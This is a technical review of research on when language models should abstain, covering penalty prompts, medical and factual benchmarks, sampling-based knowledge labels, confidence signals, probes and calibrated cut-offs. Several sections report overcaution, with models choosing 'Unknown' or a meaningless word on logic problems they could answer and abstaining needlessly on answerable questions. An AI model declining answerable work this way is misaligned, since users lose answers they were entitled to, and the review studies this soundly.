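The easiest thing to try is writing the scoring rule into the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with 11 models on three data sets: GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), MedQA (1,273 questions from medical licensing exams) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). On the two multiple-choice sets, they added "I don't know" as option E. They told the model it would get 1 point for a correct answer, get 0 for "I don't know" and lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and instructed it to maximize its expected reward. A control prompt offered "I don't know" without mentioning points.

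No model chose option E, the abstention option, in any version of MedQA across about 70,000 responses, although between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. Abstention also stayed near zero on GSM8K and was typically below 1% across the experiment. The exceptions were on GPQA, where GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions in the control version and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both increases were far too small. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right, but GPT-4o still answered almost four in five questions on a test where the models' baseline accuracy ranged from 24% to 74%.

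Not all of those answers were bad decisions. At a penalty of 1, a model that gets 94% of MedQA right has little reason to decline anything. The failure shows at 25 and 100, where the same model scores about −0.6 and −5.1 per question and would do better by abstaining throughout. (A caption in the paper puts every model below zero from a penalty of 5 upward. That can't hold for a model with 6% wrong answers, which would still score 0.64.)

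Mohamadi and colleagues also print some of the models' reasoning. At a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 found a problem about two salaries ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, and then answered 99,076.92 anyway. The researchers count this as a case where the model recognized its doubt but still gave a wrong answer. But 99,076.92 is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a natural reading of the problem, so the answer key may be wrong.

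The 11 models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-Chat (V3) and DeepSeek-Reasoner (R1), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 17B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B, and Kimi K2. All have newer successors, and none came from Anthropic. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override what models learned in training. But they tried essentially one way of stating the penalty, so the experiment is good evidence that this prompt doesn't work on those models and weaker evidence that prompting doesn't work in general.

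### Offering an option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, looked at the abstention option itself. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, takes questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions, and presents each in four versions:

| | Complete question | Key details removed |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention option | Original exam question | Model must answer without the details |
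| Abstention option added | Model may decline | Model may decline, and usually should |

GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove. To measure how unsure a model was, Machcha and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, which turns the probabilities a model gives to the options into a set of answers it can't rule out:

1. The tester sets aside some questions for calibration, here 30% of them.
2. For each calibration question, the tester computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high result means the model gave the correct option little weight.
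3. The tester finds the cut-off that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
4. On every other question, the tester makes the same calculation for each option and keeps the options at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so an option stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the first two stay in the set, whereas if it gives one option 0.95, only that option stays. The set should contain the correct answer for about 90% of new questions, provided they resemble the calibration questions. The 90% is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that the set contains the correct answer for a particular patient's case.

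Adding the abstention option enlarged these sets and raised abstention more than removing clinical details did. Doing both had the largest effect. Worked examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and larger models made little difference. There were exceptions, notably GPT-4.1, whose accuracy and uncertainty both rose in some settings.

The sets may have grown partly because the abstention option gives the model a fifth answer to assign probability to, so a set can grow even if the model is no less sure which medical answer is best. A comparison with human judgment is more informative. Annotators thought abstention was the right response to 77.6% of the questions with details removed. Measured against their judgments, abstention precision was 71.4% but recall was only 13.2%, so the models usually answered when annotators thought they should abstain. The sample may be very small, since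 the figures to two decimal places, 71.43% and 13.16%, match 5 appropriate abstentions out of 7 made and 38 needed.

Giving a model the option to abstain can matter more than model size or prompting style and still be far from enough. Mohamadi and colleagues included this option in all their MedQA prompts. MedAbstain's altered questions test whether a model abstains when it lacks facts about the patient, which a clinician could supply, rather than when it reaches the limit of its medical knowledge.

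### Separating real doubt from an effect of the prompt

Adding an option to abstain can also cause the opposite problem, where models abstain from questions they could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic problems that all had definite answers, and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

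Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked the declined problems again. The models got about 66% right, where coin-flipping would get 50%. Ling and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as proof that the models could answer and had refused for no good reason. A model that knew only about a third of the answers and flipped a coin on the rest would also reach 66%. And an answer with a 66% chance of being right is worth giving only while the error penalty λ is below about 1.9. For a service with stricter requirements, most of these "inflated" abstentions may have been the better choice.

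On the logic problems, a model that answers "Unknown" may be mistakenly claiming that the premises don't settle the conclusion, rather than admitting ignorance. "Unknown" is the correct label for some items in both sets, those whose conclusion the premises neither prove nor disprove, but this part of the experiment left those items out. When Ling and colleagues asked for the reason, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the problem being unanswerable, which fits this interpretation.

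The effect nearly disappeared on medical questions. Given the same option, the three models abstained on 0.6% to 2.5% of 500 MedQA questions, and their accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Too little abstention is the more likely problem on complete medical exam questions. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contract permits subletting, are closer to the logic problems, so an assistant that answers them needs to be checked for abstaining too often.

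A tester can separate the two effects with a few extra runs:

| Test | Sign of real doubt | Sign of a prompt effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the declined questions again without the option | Accuracy well below that on the other questions | Accuracy about the same as on the other questions |
| Replace "I don't know" with an unrelated word | Few responses choose the word | Nearly as many responses choose it |
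| Mix in questions that nobody could answer | Far more abstentions on those | A similar rate everywhere |

The rerun is the most useful of these. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right when it has to answer them all, and declines 100 of them when it is allowed to. If it got 30 of those 100 right when it had to answer, declining prevents 70 errors and loses 30 correct answers, which raises the score at any λ above 0.43. If it got 80 right, it chose no better than at random. At λ = 5, even declining at random raises the score by 20 points, because the model's 80% accuracy is below the 83% threshold. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the model recognizes its hard questions, so the tester has to compare accuracy on the declined questions with accuracy on the rest.

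The unrelated word gives weaker evidence because a model in doubt might also choose "Cerulean" to express that doubt. Both effects can also occur at once. The models in Ling and colleagues' study chose "Unknown" much more often on problems where it was the correct label, so they were not choosing it at random. Answers also vary a little between runs, so a second run without the option shows how much of a difference is noise.

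### Whether reasoning makes abstention worse

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets, many of them made up of questions with no known answer, missing information or a false premise. It found that training models to reason at length lowered their performance on abstention by 24% on average. Machcha and colleagues also found that Qwen models abstained slightly less with their thinking mode on, though they were slightly more accurate.

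Later models don't all follow this pattern. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 350 short-answer questions about obscure or invented things. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning on than with it off, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models abstained less. Fan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. The 2025 result is therefore no longer a reason to avoid reasoning models, but a team choosing a model still has reason to test it with reasoning both on and off.

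In the same test, models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and research papers than on real but little-known ones, even though the question templates were identical. Fan and colleagues think that a real obscure item leaves enough traces in the training text to encourage a guess, whereas an invented one leaves none. A support desk that tests its assistant with made-up product names will therefore probably overestimate how well it abstains. Real but rarely mentioned products make a harder test and are closer to what customers ask about.

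### What current models do on specialist facts

The most recent evidence comes from the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which consists of short factual questions in law, health, business, software engineering, science and the humanities. A model's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The best score Jackson and colleagues recorded in November 2025 was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43 on the original version of the benchmark. Some of the gain came from better abstention. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

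On the current version, from which Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 21% it failed to get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore roughly 57%. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index" (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The two strongest American models of late 2026 thus still give a wrong answer to more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly.

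Google's Gemini 4 models behave very differently. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have rates of 4%, so whatever their accuracy, they answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. Mohamadi and colleagues' doubts about whether models can follow an instruction to abstain clearly don't apply to these two, at least on short questions with an instruction that favors abstaining over error. The benchmark can't show whether Google achieved this through training, but a team that is only choosing a model doesn't need to know.

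The results by subject are less helpful. Artificial Analysis charts them with colors scaled separately for each subject, so the chart shows which model leads in law or health but not whether that model is good enough to use. In the original results, the leading model varied by subject, with three different laboratories represented among the leaders in the six subjects. A law office has reason to run its own test even if it starts from the overall ranking.

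### Long answers and later turns

Fan and colleagues found that models abstained substantially more often on short questions than in long, open-ended answers. Their main benchmark, HalluHard, tests long answers with 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Another language model asks two follow-ups after each one, and the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then retrieves the sources, reading the full text where it can, and checks whether each one exists and supports the claim. For law and medicine, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions each and checked up to five claims per response.

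The table gives the percentage of claims that failed:

| Model | Legal cases | Legal, with web search | Medical guidelines | Medical, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 35.6 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 33.0 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | – | 85.9 | – |

These rates don't measure how often the medical or legal advice is wrong, because a true claim fails if the model attaches the wrong citation, and a model working from memory will often get a citation wrong. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from research questions, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The two-point difference between GPT-5.2's legal results with and without search is too small to support a conclusion.

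Web search cut Claude's failures on medical guidelines by about two thirds, but close to three in ten claims still failed. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still had content that their source didn't support, down from 73.8%. A real link is therefore poor evidence that the model should have answered.

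Failures also became more frequent in later turns of the conversations that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn came back later. HalluHard's results cover models up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, so the levels in the table are probably too pessimistic for late 2026. Any model is still worth testing over several turns, because a single-question test would miss this increase in failures.

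### When prompting is enough

A team can decide by running two or three candidate models on questions from its own work, with an instruction that permits abstention and gives the threshold in plain words (for example, "answer only if you are at least 90% sure"). The team should settle the wording on the questions it has set aside for adjusting prompts. Prompting is enough if all of the following hold:

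- The lower end of the 95% interval for conditional accuracy is above the answer threshold, λ/(1+λ).
- When the model has to answer the questions it declined, its accuracy on them is below that threshold.
- Both results hold in each important subject, and in later turns if users will have conversations with the system.
- Coverage is high enough that staff can deal with the questions the model declines.

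If the only problem is that accuracy on declined questions is too high, the model is over-abstaining, and a less cautious instruction may fix it. If conditional accuracy is too low under every reasonable prompt, the team needs a better way to estimate which answers are likely to be right, and may also need to train the model. A good average can hide weak answers, so the team can also ask each question several times and separately check the answers that change.

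Whether Claude Fable 5.2 abstains often enough depends on λ. On AA-Omniscience, about 87% of its answers were right, leaving partly correct ones aside. That is above the 80% threshold for a support desk with λ = 4, roughly at the threshold for the law office with λ = 6.9, and below the 94% threshold for the clinic with λ = 16.5. A model that had Gemini 4's hallucination rate of 4% and got half of the questions right would be right in 96% of its answers, which is enough for the clinic, but the pharmacist would then receive almost half of the questions.

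## Estimating which questions a model can answer

If no prompt makes a model decline the questions it can't answer, a team has to estimate which questions the model can answer. The team can ask the model each training question several times and count how often its answer matches the reference answer. Users' questions have no reference answers, so the team has to look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output or internal calculations.

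### Labeling questions by repeated sampling

The standard procedure gives each training question a *boundary label*, which marks it as known or unknown to the model:

1. The team collects questions from its field, each with a reference answer.
2. The model answers each question N times, with some randomness in its choice of words. N is often 10.
3. A grader compares each answer with the reference.
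4. The team divides the number of correct answers by N.
5. If the result reaches a chosen cut-off, the question counts as known. Otherwise it counts as unknown.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, estimated which trivia questions Llama 2 could answer by using ten of its answers to each. By default, they counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) counts a question as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drops the rest. The most lenient rule counts a question as known if at least one answer is right.

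The table gives the chance that a question ends up labeled as known, if the ten answers are independent:

| How often the model is right | At least 1 of 10 right | At least 6 of 10 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 94% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100% | over 99% | 35% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The lenient rule fails badly on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right (1 − 0.75⁸), so the rule labels 90% of the questions as known even if the model knows nothing. Requiring five right answers out of eight cuts this to about 3%. The lenient rule is still useful for finding facts that the model might recall with a better prompt.

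The strictest rule has the opposite problem, rejecting about two thirds of the questions that a model gets right 90% of the time, even though a support desk with an error penalty λ of 4 would want those answers. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on more "unknown" labels refuses more often. A sensible starting cut-off is therefore the answer threshold, λ/(1+λ), which is 0.8 for the support desk, or eight right answers out of ten.

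Ten answers give only a rough estimate. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error of the share of correct answers is about 0.16, so the measured share will often be 0.3 or 0.7. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 answers. A team can save money by drawing extra answers only for questions near the cut-off. It can also drop those questions from the training set, but then the model gets no training on the hardest decisions, and the test set still has to include such questions.

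The label should also match the way the finished system answers. If the system gives one sampled answer, the share of correct samples estimates its chance of being right. If it takes several samples and gives the most common answer, the team should grade that answer, since six right samples out of ten would produce a correct response.

Even a very large number of sampled answers can miss some of what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, drawing 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. On 56% of the questions, all the answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, a classifier reading the model's internal state ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of the questions, although the model had never produced it. "Unknown"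 is still the right label for such a question, because a system can't give users an answer it never generates.

### Wording, temperature and grading

Labels depend on how the question is worded, so a team can spread its samples over several wordings taken from real queries, for example two answers to each of five wordings. Asking the model whether a statement is true is a poor substitute for sampling its answers. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Llama 2 judged 30% of a set of made-up biological facts to be true, but produced none of them when asked the questions directly.

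*Temperature* controls how often the model departs from its most probable next word. At 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so ten samples provide little more information than one. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how mentions of a patient's religion or sexual orientation affect medical answers, draws ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 and reshuffles the multiple-choice options each time. Without reshuffling, a model that tends to choose option B would look consistent, and would seem to know the answer whenever B was correct. Gekhman and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers and can lower the share of correct ones, so labels are most useful when they come from the settings the finished system will use. If that system looks up documents, the labeling runs should include those documents too.

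Grading errors also affect the estimate. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the response contained the reference answer, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on trivia. This check would reject "24,800,000 Btu" when the reference answer is "24.8 million". A grader that measures similarity in meaning might accept "28.0 million", which differs by only two digits. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to grade answers because string matching misjudges paraphrases and answers that are more or less specific than the reference.

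If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers at random, a question that the model always gets right passes the all-ten rule only 35% of the time. If the grader instead rejects the same phrasing every time, it rejects all ten answers to a tenth of these questions, and drawing more samples won't help. A specialist should therefore read some of the answers to questions labeled "unknown".

A boundary label is valid only for the model that produced the answers. Training can add knowledge, but it may also weaken the model's recall of facts it knew before. A team therefore needs to relabel its questions after any training that could change what the model knows, and before using the labels to teach abstention. Some reinforcement learning methods avoid fixed labels by re-estimating the boundary during training.

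### Confidence signals for new questions

Repeated sampling can't label a user's question, because there is no reference answer to grade against, but a system can still attach a confidence score to its answer. Researchers usually judge such scores by their *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

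Two recent studies compare several signals on medical questions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports results for Gemma-7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical licensing-exam questions. Their system answers each question eight times. If the answers differ, it looks up documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

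| Signal | Extra work | AUROC on BioASQ | AUROC on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Little or none, if the probabilities are available | 0.678 | 0.400 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | One short query | 0.790 | 0.602 |
| Confidence stated in words | A few words or a short query | – | 0.585 |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers | – | 0.677 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, compared by meaning | 0.842 | 0.681 |

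**Token probability.** A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and these can be multiplied or averaged over the whole answer. The BioASQ figure comes from a variant that combines the probabilities of several answers. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* calls this method unsuitable for proprietary models, whose developers may not release the probabilities.

The signal is easiest to interpret when the answer is a single letter. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) ranked answers by the gap in probability between the top two options. A Qwen model got 43.9% of all English questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth it was most confident about. On the Arabic questions, the error rate fell much less, from 57.0% to 35.4%. The two sets contain different questions, so language may not be the only reason for the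 difference.

In longer answers, token probability also reflects choices of phrasing. A model may assign a high probability to the figure but a much lower one to the word "about" in front of it. In Wang and colleagues' test, the exam system wrote out detailed reasoning, which may explain why average token probability did worse than chance.

The system can ask the model to judge its own answer. It shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability the model gives the word "True", called P(True), as the estimate. In early experiments, Gekhman and colleagues found that P(True) worked substantially better than asking the model to state a confidence score in words. How well it works depends on the task. For the same Gemma model, the AUROC was 0.790 on biomedical questions but only 0.573 on arithmetic word problems.

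**Agreement and semantic entropy.** The simplest version of agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. For free text, *semantic entropy* first groups the answers by meaning. A second model usually decides whether two answers each imply the other, and answers that do go into the same group. The score is then:

SE = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. If ten answers to the coke question split into six for 24.8, three for 28.0 and one for 26.0, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The original version weights the groups by token probability, but counting answers did almost as well on BioASQ (0.840 against 0.842). The method therefore also works with models whose token probabilities aren't available.

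*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared such signals on clinical questions and found that semantic entropy was the strongest overall. It worked well even with Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model tested. Models built for biomedicine or for reasoning did not consistently give better estimates than general-purpose models.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes most methods of this kind as comparing the answers in pairs and then combining the comparisons into one score. In technical fields, the comparison is more likely to be the weak point, because a general-purpose comparison model may fail to distinguish two dosing instructions that differ only in a number or the word "not".

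A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes as input the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To build one, a team runs the model on questions with reference answers, saves the activations from one layer, and trains the classifier to predict which of the model's answers are right. The finished probe needs no reference answers and adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's activations.

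Gekhman and colleagues measured how often a probe, token probability and P(True) each ranked a right answer above a wrong one for the same question. The probe beat the best of the other methods by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The questions covered general facts about people, books and products, so a medical or legal team would have to train and test a probe on its own questions.

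### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In Wang and colleagues' test, all eight first-round answers agreed on 746 of the MedQA questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical exam, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

No cut-off on first-round agreement could therefore have reduced the error rate on MedQA below 13.4%. Answers with that error rate are worth giving only if λ is below about 6.5, so even the best cut-off would leave slightly too many errors for the law office, where λ = 6.9. Newer and larger models make fewer errors on such questions, but agreement among their samples still can't distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer.

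Common misconceptions cause the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on activations.

To gather more evidence on unanimous answers, Wang and colleagues measured whether the eight explanations supported one another, and had the system search for documents that contradicted the answer and then answer again. Across three medical exams, the majority answer changed after the search for 14% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Telling the model to challenge the answer without giving it documents changed none of the 746 votes.

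Combining the two checks gave an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous MedQA answers, and adding token probability raised it to 0.730. But roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers survived the challenge. The challenge also took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers. That delay may be acceptable for research queries but not for a live support chat.

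### Using a probe to clean boundary labels

Probes can also improve the labels on training questions. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that labels near the boundary are unreliable because they include lucky guesses and answers that failed for reasons of format. They remove such questions as follows:

1. The model answers 10,000 trivia questions once each, and a grader marks the answers.
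2. The researchers train a probe to separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. The probe draws a flat dividing surface through the space of activations.
3. They measure how far each of the remaining questions lies from that surface.
4. They keep the 25% that lie farthest away and use the side of the surface as the label.
5. They fine-tune the model to answer the questions on one side and say "I don't know" to those on the other.

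The gray zone is the region near the surface, where the two groups overlap. The probe's AUROC was below 0.6 for the 10% of questions closest to the surface.

To test the idea, An and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on questions at different distances. They scored it with an F1 that covers both answering known questions and declining unknown ones. Training on the farthest quarter of the questions gave a score of 77.6 on trivia, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. Keeping only 6.25% of the questions lowered the score to 68.1, because too few examples remained.

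The advantage over plain repeated sampling is small. Sampling ten answers per question and keeping only the questions with all right or all wrong answers scored 76.2. A second version of the probe method, which reads the activations after the model has answered, scored 75.6, slightly below sampling. The main advantage of the probe method may be that it needs one answer per question instead of ten. The experiments used general trivia and science questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so a specialist team should compare probe labels with sampling labels on its own data before relying on a probe.

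### Why a model may answer despite signs of not knowing

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model might answer even when its activations contain signs that it should abstain. The researchers studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before writing its first token, a model gives every possible token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. They called the result the *margin*. A positive margin favors answering. The margin's sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

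The tests mixed answerable questions with ones that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. The margin separated the two groups fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin was still positive. It was lower than on answerable questions, but not low enough to make the model abstain.

The margin is the sum of contributions from many small components of the model. To find the important ones, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close them. The components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close form the circuit, which contained about 5% of the components in a typical model.

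Components that favor answering tended to come in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Multiplying the answering components' output by 10 nearly eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but multiplying the abstaining components' output by as much as 1,000 still left many unanswerable questions answered.

A small network that takes the components as separate inputs can make better use of them. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than with the margin alone, and it cut the rate of needless abstention from 32% to 12.7%.

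This study didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the main concern at a knowledge boundary. A model that has never learned the heating value of coke may show no comparable sign of uncertainty. A signal that works on one problem can also fail on the other. Semantic entropy was the best signal in the BioASQ comparison, but its average AUROC in this study ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 across models.

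### Generating test questions automatically

All of these methods need questions from the field, and writing them takes time. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to generate them. One model writes a question, a smaller target model answers it, and the system computes the entropy of the answer from its token probabilities. The reward is higher when entropy changes more from one question to the next, which steers the search toward places where the target model goes from confident to unsure. Questions with an entropy of 40 or less count as within the knowledge boundary, and those at 170 or more count as beyond it.

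These labels are an unreliable guide to what the model knows, because the method never checks whether an answer is correct. One question within the boundary is about which treaty ended "the Russo-Persian War". There were several such wars, so a confident answer might refer to the wrong one. The examples beyond the boundary include "What challenges might future telemedicine face?", which a model can answer reasonably well in many ways. Values near 200 are far too large for the entropy of a single token, so the method presumably sums entropy over the whole answer, which would give long answers high scores whatever their quality.

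The method is more useful for proposing questions than for labeling them. A clinic could generate candidate questions on a topic, have a pharmacist remove the vague ones and write reference answers to the rest, and then label those questions by repeated sampling.

### Turning a score into a cut-off with a bounded error rate

A confidence score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right. But if higher scores generally go with better answers, a team can use a separate set of graded questions, the *calibration set*, to find a safe cut-off. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that works with any score:

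1. The team runs the finished system on the calibration questions and records the score and correctness of each answer.
2. It considers a list of possible cut-offs, fixed in advance.
3. For each cut-off, it counts the answers that pass and the errors among them.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate, which allows for luck in a small sample.
5. It chooses the cut-off that lets the most answers through while keeping this limit at or below the target. If no cut-off qualifies, the target is out of reach with this model and score.

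Suppose the target is a 5% error rate, the team wants 95% confidence, and 200 answers pass a cut-off. If the team is considering only this cut-off, it qualifies with up to four errors. If the team is comparing 20 cut-offs, one may look good by chance. The theorem allows for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee by 20, so the cut-off qualifies only if there are no more than two errors.

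Dong and Shinnou leave out this correction in their experiments, so their main theorem doesn't cover the version they tested. The measured error rates mostly stayed below the target anyway. On common-sense questions, however, the method found a cut-off for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target in only 14 of 100 random splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. If a team keeps drawing new calibration sets until one produces a cut-off, it is likely to pick a set where the error rate is low by chance.

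Strict targets also reduce coverage. With semantic entropy as the score and a 5% target, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of trivia questions. Qwen2.5-3B had no usable cut-off in 34 of 100 splits and answered only 24% of the questions in the others.

A team can set the target by subtracting its answer threshold from 1, which gives 5.7% for the clinic with λ = 16.5. The guarantee covers only the average over all the answers that pass, so the team can also check the error rate among answers just above the cut-off and raise the cut-off if that rate is too high.

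The conformal prediction sets that Machcha and colleagues used don't provide this guarantee on their own, because they contain the correct option for 90% of all questions, not necessarily for 90% of the answered ones. Suppose a system answers only when the set contains a single option, and that this happens on half of the questions. The 10% of questions whose sets miss the correct option could all fall in that half, so up to 20% of the system's answers could be wrong.

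Wang and colleagues applied a related method to unanimous medical answers, using their two extra checks as the score. With a target error rate of 15%, the system could answer about 55% of the unanimous questions, or 32% of the whole exam, and 9% of its answers were wrong. Adding more calibration questions from the same exam raised the 55% to 89%. Even then, the system could meet a 10% target, which is looser than the clinic's 5.7%, on only 22% of the unanimous questions.

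### When future questions differ from the calibration set

These guarantees assume that future questions come from the same mix as the calibration set and that the system doesn't change. When Wang and colleagues pooled calibration questions from two medical exams, MedQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro, no cut-off qualified at any of their targets, because the error rates in the two sets differed too much. The Arabic and English results show a similar risk, since accepting the most confident fifth of answers led to an error rate of about 10% in one set and 35% in the other.

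Changes in a specialist field can break the assumption that new cases will resemble the calibration data. A new clinical guideline can make a familiar answer wrong while the model remains just as confident. A product launch brings questions about parts the model has never seen, and an outage can fill a support desk with hundreds of versions of one ticket. Staff may also begin to answer the easy questions themselves and send the assistant only the hard ones. If the provider updates the model, the calibration becomes invalid even if the questions stay the same.

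A team can calibrate separately for each subject and language if it has enough questions, and recalibrate after a known change. To catch unexpected changes, it can regularly grade a random sample of the answers users received, but small samples are slow to reveal a problem. If the error rate is supposed to be 5% and the team raises an alarm at ten or more errors in 100 answers, a single check will give a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the true rate has doubled to 10%, it will miss the change about 45% of the time.

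## Training on domain knowledge without teaching the model to guess

When a model lacks the knowledge to answer important questions, a team can try to fine-tune it on the missing answers, but the model may also learn to guess. Suppose a manufacturer uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach an assistant 500 fault codes that never appeared in public text. The model can reproduce the target answers by memorizing what each code means, but it is easier to learn that a question about a fault code gets a short, definite answer that names a part. A model that has learned this pattern will also name a part when asked about a code it was never taught.

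### Two experiments from 2024

A year before *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this danger on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short questions about people, places and works. The model answered each question under ten different prompts, giving its most probable answer and 16 sampled answers each time. The researchers then sorted the questions into four categories:

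| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorized the whole set, and its accuracy on test questions had fallen, most of all where the set contained many unknown facts. A simple formula fitted the results well:

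test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

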